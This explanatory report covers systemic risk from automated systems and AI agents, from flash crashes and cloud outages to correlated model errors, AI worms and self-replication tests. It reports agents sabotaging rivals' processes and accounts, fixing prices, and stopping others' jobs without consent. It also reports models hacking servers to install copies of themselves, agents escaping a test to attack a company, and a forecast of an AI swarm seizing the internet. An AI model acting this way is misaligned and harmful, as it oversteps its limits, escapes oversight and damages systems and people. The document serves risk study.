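In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 sudden falls and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. These events became far more common at durations too short for a person to react. Johnson and colleagues proposed that only programs compete at such speeds, and that many crowd into the same trades because they use similar strategies.

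The count is better evidence of speed than of feedback. A single large order can use up all the offers near the current price and move a share's price within milliseconds, without any feedback loop. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) also notes that prices jump without new information in markets where people do the trading. To tell a loop from a large order, researchers need records of the individual orders as well as the prices.

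### The Amazon outage of October 2025

In October 2025, two copies of the same maintenance program interfered with each other and started a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The fault affected DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia on which many other Amazon services depend. Computers find it through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly writes plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to apply these plans, so that updates continue if one copy fails. The failure took four steps:

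1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the latest plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up of very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just come into use, and all of DynamoDB's addresses in the region disappeared.

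Like the cooling program, the delayed Enactor acted on old information. The deletion also blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They finished at 2:25 am Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the fault.

The disruption continued for about another twelve hours, partly because the recovery created feedback loops. Amazon's server-management system holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it has to keep renewing, and the renewals depended on the DynamoDB database. By the time DynamoDB returned, so many leases had lapsed that the system's attempts to re-establish them timed out before they could finish. Each timeout added more work to the queue, and the longer queue caused more timeouts. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am they began limiting new work and restarting the management machines, which cleared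 the queues.

Another loop developed in the health checks that remove faulty machines from service. The checks began testing new servers before their network connections were ready, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed. Software repeatedly removed them and put them back, which added to the load on the checking system and slowed the checks. The delay triggered an automatic switch away from whole groups of machines, some of which were working. Engineers turned off this automatic switching at 9:36 am, and the missing capacity returned.

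The Flash Crash, the ultrafast price events and the Amazon outage all came from conventional automation, which follows rules that people have written in advance, and none involved AI agents. They show what feedback loops between fairly simple programs can do, but claims about agents built on language models need separate evidence.

### What language-model agents change

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes, under "destabilising dynamics", how AI systems that adapt to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops and become unpredictable. It also warns that a small change in the agents, or in how they are connected, can dramatically change the behaviour of the whole group. The paper notes that most AI safety research concerns a single system.

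A feedback loop's gain is harder to determine when the loop includes agents. An engineer can use the 9 per cent rule to calculate how the program will respond to higher volume, but has to measure an agent's response, which may depend on a single phrase. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed three language models a hoax that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. One of the models, Gemini, sold its shares in 28 per cent of trials with the original wording, which named Barack Obama, and in 96 per cent when "the President" replaced his name. When it did not sell in response to the original wording, it usually recognised the hoax.

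Agents also respond to ordinary text, so a news story or a message can connect systems that share no data feed. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warns that interactions between agents create dependencies that are hard to understand, which makes it harder to predict how the effects of cyber incidents will cascade.

Agents are closer in speed to people than to high-frequency trading programs. TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design, took more than four minutes to make a decision in Wang and Saxena's tests, while high-frequency trading takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

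### Agents in simulated markets

Robinhood, a US brokerage, reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. To find out what many such agents might do together, they first gave each of three models (DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna) 108 market situations, three times each. In each situation, the model held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. When the situation included a fake headline about an accounting investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always the whole holding. When only the price had changed, the models differed more: Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

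Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 simulated agents with these measured habits into a market for one share with a true value of $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and selling moved the price more when the market was volatile. A fall of at least 5 per cent counted as a flash crash. The table gives the results for DeepSeek agents, from 50 runs of each setting. In the last column, a large outside sale modelled on the 2010 flash crash starts the fall.

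| Number of agents | Runs in which the fake headline causes a flash crash | Average deepest fall after the outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 92% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 100% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 100% | 23.7% |

The two columns show different mechanisms. The headline crash needs no feedback, because every agent reads the same news and sells within four minutes. Luna agents, which ignored price changes, caused it too. The deeper fall after the outside sale, to which Luna agents added nothing, comes from a loop in which falling prices cause losses, losses prompt sales, and sales lower the price again.

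Faster decisions made the loop worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall after the outside sale reached 35.9 per cent. These agents push in the same direction as the disturbance, so extra speed lets them sell more before other traders can respond. Fresher information helps in the cooling example because the program there pushes against the error.

The most severe feedback loop in Wang and Saxena's study came from a fixed stop-loss rule they added, not from a language model's judgement. The rule sold an agent's shares once its loss reached 3 per cent. In 400 of 450 runs, each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit, and the price fell by more than half. A simple rule that many traders share can therefore be more dangerous than a model's less predictable choices.

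The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the assumptions. When the time between decisions varied from one to ten minutes across agents, the headline caused a crash in 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents and 97 per cent with 600. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents caused no crashes. Crashing a market five times as deep took about 1,500 agents. To check the method, Wang and Saxena had Luna make live decisions for 200 agents after the headline. The market crashed in nine runs out of ten, the same rate as when the agents followed Luna's measured habits.

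The simulation is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weak evidence of how likely a real crash is. The simulated share was thinly traded, and the agents were much simpler than a full trading system. Real accounts also differ from one another in the shares they hold and the instructions they follow.

Agents can also settle into a harmful pattern without runaway escalation. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public listings board.

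### Agents that share resources

Outside finance, computing capacity is a more likely place for feedback loops to form. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The more requests there were, the harder it was to get a place, which gave every agent a reason to keep sending them.

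Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each agent mistook the others' changes for sabotage. They wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes, and some disabled the others' accounts. The conflict escalated because each agent's defence looked like an attack to the other two and drew a stronger response.

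Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, and the outcome varied between them. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater capability did not reliably prevent escalation, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching a truce.

Agents in a group can also do worse simply because they all react alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that nine agents completed fewer jobs when they all saw the same number than when each saw a different one, though the overall split of requests between two resources barely changed.

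*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when agents work for different people, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. Each setting compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages.

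In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted more than their shared budget allowed. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator averaged 64 per cent, the teams that could talk 30 per cent and the silent teams 7 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding averages were 32, 12 and 2 per cent.

These teams mostly stalled rather than running away. As the teams that communicated grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. GPT and Qwen agents were more forceful, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other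 runs of the same scenario, so the group's total gain could hide a loss to an individual user.

As with the Amazon Enactor, agents handling the group orders and bookings often acted on outdated information, in this case because messages reached them late. One user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the study tested whether the final order respected it. The request had been sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but the agent had received it before acting in only 47 to 67 per cent. Agents that had not yet received the request honoured it far less often.

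When the failed Opus 5 runs were repeated with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded. About 46 per cent succeeded when repeated without the rule, so the rule accounts for only part of the improvement.

Teams of agents sometimes did worse when they could message each other. In the clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without messaging and 70 per cent with it, though both groups could read shared patient notes. Clearer booking instructions raised the messaging teams' success rate from 71 to 95 per cent across all the clinic scenarios, above the coordinator's 84 per cent. Separate agents can therefore work well together under good rules, but agents that meet by chance in a shared system may have nobody to set those rules.

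## Shared models and suppliers that fail together

Many systems can fail at the same moment without affecting one another. If a thousand firms use the same payroll program and it cannot handle 29 February, all thousand payrolls stop on that date. This is called a common-mode failure, and its size depends on how much the systems have in common.

### Why large numbers give no safety

Suppose each of n systems fails on a given day with probability p. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the failures of any two systems, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The share of systems that fail is an average of n ones and zeros. Each system has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair has a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p). Adding these up gives the variance of the share:

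p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

As n grows, 1/n approaches zero, but the second term in the brackets approaches ρ. With p at 0.01 and n at 1,000, an average of ten systems fail per day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the share that fails is about 0.3 percentage points, so between 4 and 16 systems fail on most days. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3.2 points. Going from a thousand systems to a million would reduce the standard deviation to 0.01 points if failures are independent, but would barely change it if the correlation is 0.1. The share that fails has about the same variance for a thousand systems with a correlation of 0.1 as for ten independent systems.

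Two networks of a thousand systems can have the same average failure rate, about 1 per cent, and the same correlation between failures, about 0.1, but very different worst days. In one network, about 110 systems fail on one day in eleven, and none fail on the other days. In the other, about nine fail on an ordinary day, but all thousand fail on one day in a thousand.

A shared fault also makes backups much less effective. Three independent systems that each fail one day in a hundred will all be down one day in a million. In the network that occasionally fails as a whole, any three systems are all down about one day in a thousand.

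### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to Falcon, a program from the US security company CrowdStrike, crashed millions of Windows computers. Falcon monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Part of it loads early during startup and runs in the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of detection rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields when the program supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the first rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to look it up. One of the new rules in July required a particular value there. An automated checker, written as if all 21 values would be supplied, approved the rule. Computers that received it crashed when they tried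 to read the missing value. CrowdStrike did not release the update in stages, which would have exposed the problem on a small group of computers first.

The CrowdStrike outage was a minor event by the variance formula, which counts every system equally. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. CrowdStrike had only about 15 per cent of its market in 2023, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The outage still hit roughly three-quarters of the top health-care companies and banks, and every airline in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

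Parametrix (2024), a company that monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that the outage directly cost the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. Health-care companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion. The average loss was $143 million for an airline and $6 million for a manufacturer. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the total. It published the estimate only five days after the outage, and the figure leaves out smaller firms and most companies outside the United States.

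*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 per cent), based on scans of their internet-facing systems. Of the disrupted services, 58 per cent recovered within six hours and about 8 per cent were out for more than 48. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing machines by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

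No AI agent took part in the failure. Engineers wrote the faulty rules that the program followed, and CrowdStrike describes those rules as separate from Falcon's AI models. The failure is therefore evidence about shared suppliers in general. It shows that a supplier with a modest market share can stop a large part of an economy in one morning, and that most of the damage can be over within days.

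### Errors that language models share

CrowdStrike's customers all ran the same program. Organisations that buy AI models from different companies can still fail together, because the models make many of the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of tests, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies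 and had different designs.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would mislead people too. But why the errors coincide matters little for a common-mode failure. If every model in use gets a question wrong, every organisation that relies on one of them gets a wrong answer.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which response was better in each of 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the variance formula, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five smaller models had an error correlation of 0.21 and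 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues also found that when a fault affects only a few of the judges, the average measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. An organisation that wants to know whether its models could fail together therefore has to check which models err on which cases.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to study the effects of many organisations relying on shared judgement. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of this agreement among the models is reasonable, because a few applicants may suit the job badly by any standard. But an applicant whom the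 models misjudge gains little from applying to more firms.

These studies measure answers to test questions, so their correlations do not carry over directly to agents that trade shares or manage servers. But they rule out the assumption that models from separate companies fail independently. In the variance example, a correlation of only 0.1 removed nearly all the protection that comes from large numbers.

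### Similar models in finance

The European Systemic Risk Board is the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for its scientific advisory committee, describes how shared models and shared suppliers could both cause trouble.

Firms that rely on the same few models are likely to hold similar investments and react to news in similar ways. When bad news arrives, they sell the same assets together and prices drop. Firms that invested with borrowed money may then have to sell more, which lowers prices further. If firms learn that a model they all use has a flaw, they may also rush to undo the investments it led them to make.

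Conventional stress tests can miss the risk from shared models because they trace what banks owe one another. Two banks with no dealings between them can still lose money at the same time if their models recommended the same bonds.

The other concern is the small number of suppliers. Building a leading model is extremely expensive, and thousands of companies use AI that traces back to a handful of providers. A software fault or a ransomware attack at one of them could disrupt many financial firms at once. Switching is costly, so a firm could not quickly replace a provider that failed.

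A second supplier protects a bank well against an outage, but less well against selling at the same time as other banks. If the bank switches to another company's model and that model produces the same output, the bank still sells at the same moment. The measured correlations suggest this would happen fairly often.

Cecchetti and colleagues give a reasoned list of dangers but do not estimate how large each one is. They note that flash crashes, including the one in 2010, have so far had a limited effect on the financial system. They also attribute the risks to how companies choose to use AI, which companies and regulators can change. The best support for the joint-selling argument comes from simulations such as Wang and Saxena's, in which one false headline made most agents sell within minutes.

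### Oversight of critical suppliers

Financial regulators mainly supervise banks, insurers and trading firms. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, the EU authorities responsible for the stability of the whole financial system cannot regulate AI providers, because these companies are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European financial supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical, inspect them and issue recommendations. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers, and financial regulators can then set rules for the services those suppliers provide. Neither law is specific to AI, but either could cover an AI provider if enough financial firms depended on it.

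Both laws mostly aim to keep services running and secure. That helps with a failure like CrowdStrike's, but much less with a model that stays online and leads hundreds of firms to sell the same bonds.

Supervising only the firms that use AI can also miss risks that those firms don't know about. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. A bank knows how it uses the model but may never learn of the weaknesses. The companies in between adapt the model and may add risks of their own. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also regulate its suppliers, each according to what it knows and controls. They cite a 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that delegating decisions to AI agents could leave regulators unable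 to identify a responsible person.

The tools that Cecchetti and colleagues propose to address joint selling apply mostly to financial firms and products. They include adjusting how much capital and easily sold assets firms must hold, labelling financial products that use AI, and making both providers and users of AI bear some of the risk. They conclude, with qualifications, that the existing tools for controlling systemic risk are sufficient.

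### Varied models and human herding

Choosing dissimilar models seems to reduce firms' risk of shared failure without eliminating it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by using a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in their answers to open-ended questions. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, adjusting for wrong answers that are common across all models. The most dissimilar pairs had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance would produce.

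In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities each independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using several companies' models and three programming languages. Of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two of the 48 programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which was the same for every model.

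Combining the programs was still worthwhile. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that took the majority answer failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

Other results are less encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the gain was less than a third of that expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Models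 that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Variety can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. A bank choosing for itself would probably prefer the more accurate panel, and so would its competitors. If they all adopted it, each bank would make fewer errors, but they would all still make those errors at the same time. The benefit of variety goes mostly to the market as a whole, so each firm has little reason to give up accuracy for it.

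How much variety helps also depends on the disturbance. Wang and Saxena's three models responded differently to falling prices but similarly to the fake headline, so a market with a mixture of them would be better protected from a price spiral than from a false report of fraud.

The other reply is that people herd too. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that financial professionals learn the same theories from the same textbooks, and that four companies supply more than half of the market for risk-management systems, but they think AI may make this herding worse. Selling together is also sometimes justified. If the report of fraud is true, the shares are worth less, and in a working market their price should fall quickly.

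The risk depends mainly on whether models react more alike than the people they replace. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a rough comparison from forecasting. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The gap probably overstates the difference between the models and people. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who sensibly give an event a 30 per cent chance will appear to err in the same direction whether or not it happens. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions. All three models also received the same short description of each event, whereas people find their own information, and so would trading agents with different data and instructions.

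Models could also make people more alike if many consult the same few before deciding. Spiro tested this by comparing predictions on 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the events' actual outcomes explained the shift. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters who may be less inclined than most people to copy a model.

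## AI agents that spread from machine to machine

Software that copies itself has to reach each machine it infects, whereas models that share an error can fail together without being in contact.

An AI agent must go through four stages to spread from machine to machine. First, it gains access to a machine it has no right to control. Second, it obtains computing power, either on that machine or by finding money to rent some elsewhere. Third, it copies itself or recruits agents that are already running. Fourth, it survives people's attempts to remove it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) drew up a similar list in 2025 for RepliBench, a set of tests of self-copying. AISI's list also requires the agent to obtain its own weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

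Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, so Claude or GPT could run elsewhere only if someone, or the model itself, stole the weights. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely across the internet on 2 November 1988. The worm checked whether each machine already had a copy. Morris expected some administrators to fake the answer, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. This rate was far too high, and copies piled up on the same machines until they were too slow to use.

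The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that both the total and the 10 per cent infection rate were guesses. University researchers analysed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day.

A crude program with one badly chosen number was thus enough to start a runaway process. The program was easy to stop once people understood it, because it relied on a few known flaws. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that later worms had the same weakness, including WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. An AI worm might not have this weakness, since an agent can look for a different way into each machine.

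### When an infection grows

For a worm, the branching ratio is the average number of new machines that each infected machine compromises before clean-up:

branching ratio = attempts per day × share that succeed × days before clean-up

Suppose each copy of an agent tries to spread to another machine twice a day, and one in ten attempts succeeds. If defenders remove each copy after three days, it makes an average of 0.6 new copies and the outbreak fades. If they take ten days, it makes an average of 2 and the outbreak grows.

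This treats all machines alike, but some have far more connections than others. Let k be the number of links a machine has to other machines, ⟨k⟩ the average of k across the network and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square. Let τ (tau) be the average number of times an infected machine passes the worm along any one link before clean-up. In the standard approximation, the infection can keep spreading when

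τ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

The number of links is squared because links affect both catching the worm and passing it on. A machine with 200 links has 50 times as many ways to catch the worm as a machine with four and, once infected, 50 times as many machines to pass it to. If every machine has the same number of links, the threshold is one divided by that number, as in the simple epidemic described earlier.

For example, take a network of 1,000 machines in which 990 have four links each and ten have 200. The average number of links per machine is about 6, the average of the squared number is about 416, and the threshold is 0.014. If every machine had six links, the threshold would be 0.17. With the ten hubs, a worm can spread if it crosses each link about one time in 70, rather than one time in six. If the links are random, defenders can raise the threshold to about 0.33 by making the hubs immune, because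 the other machines also lose their links to the hubs.

These links are usually forms of access rather than cables. An administrator's account that can log in to every computer in a company is a hub, and so is a supplier whose updates install automatically on customers' machines, as CrowdStrike's did. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who argues that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Organisations usually guard such hubs more closely than ordinary machines, an advantage for defenders that the formula leaves out.

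### Tests of self-copying

The first AI worm was a text prompt that spread from one AI email assistant to another through the messages they handled. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024, as Guan and colleagues recount. The worm needed no computing power of its own because it used existing agents instead of copying an agent. It could spread only among assistants that read and send messages.

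A year later, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues used RepliBench to test five leading models on 86 tasks, each covering one part of self-copying. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication yet, though the models could do many parts of it and were improving quickly.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested hacking and self-replication together by giving an agent a single prompt to break into a server and install a working AI model there. Claude and GPT could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused.

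| Attacking model | Model it installed | Runs that ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% |
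| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% |

The 81 per cent success rate for Opus 4.6 is of little use for predicting an outbreak, because the copy it leaves behind is Qwen and the next attack succeeds at Qwen's rate. Each copy of a model with a 33 per cent success rate must make just over three attempts on suitable servers, on average, to keep the branching ratio above 1. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6 per cent of runs against the third server in a chain, and at that rate each copy would need about 17 attempts.

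Refusals would slow an outbreak further. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first server. But an attacker who controls an open-weight model can train it not to refuse, and Air and colleagues could often avoid refusals just by describing the task differently.

The longest unassisted chain began with one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. The model copied itself to servers in the United States, then Finland, then India, and each copy launched the next attack. The researchers ended the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes. It shows that copies can make further copies without help, but one chain is not enough to estimate how often this would work.

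The servers were easy targets, each with a single, simple weakness and no defences, and the prompt specified which one to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside a laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs, the processors that run AI models.

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues described a worm that chose its own route through a simulated company network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on one GPU. Across 15 runs, after seven days without human help, it had taken control of 23.1 machines on average and installed itself on 20.4 of them. In two runs it reached a seventh generation, a copy six steps removed from the first copies.

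Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. It usually failed because it chose a sensible attack and then wrote faulty code. But the copies kept retrying difficult machines, and one success per machine was enough. On three additional machines, the researchers planted flaws made public only after the model's training had ended. Given the published information about these flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one old flaw would have stopped WannaCry but not this worm.

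The network was close to a worst case. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers had also built special tools for the copying step, because the model kept making errors there on its own.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. The number of infected machines rose steadily at first, then slowed when only machines that were hard to infect were left. An epidemic with plenty of targets would have accelerated, because each new copy adds another attacker. A network of 33 machines is too small to tell whether this worm's spread could accelerate in that way.

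In both studies, people told the agents to spread. The evidence is mixed on whether agents would do so on their own initiative. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025, though the success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when their work came under pressure.

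### Breaking into a hardened network

Stronger models can now get past much better defences, at least when nobody is watching. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

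Two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation by December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the simulation's protected research section in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

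The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an alarm. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, lacked the cloud services that most organisations use and had one of Windows' built-in protections turned off.

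Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test had no defenders, which is unrealistic for a large bank but less so for a small hospital, since many organisations lack a capable security team.

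Results against real software are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of easy challenges and 39 per cent of hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

The December test is strong evidence for the first stage of spreading but provides none for the other three. The models had no internet connection, and their task was to take control of one part of a network without copying anything to it. Company safety rules also emphasize attack ability over self-replication. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber risk by a model's ability to find serious flaws and attack hardened targets without human help. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI has moved self-replication to a research category that no longer delays a release, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds for its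 stricter safeguards.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 arguing that the AI industry should slow down. Among other concerns, he cited the July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that a swarm of such agents might be able to seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months using a "persistent botnet", a group of hijacked machines under common control (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

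Many headlines left out a condition of Amodei's forecast. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he was describing a swarm more capable than the July agents but similarly misaligned, meaning it would have a similar tendency to pursue things nobody asked for. The forecast covers March to September 2027. Even after that period, it will be hard to judge whether he was right, because a swarm could be capable of a takeover that never happens.

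Several security experts rejected the forecast when Sabin asked them about it. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and said its proponents skip the steps between the concept and reality.

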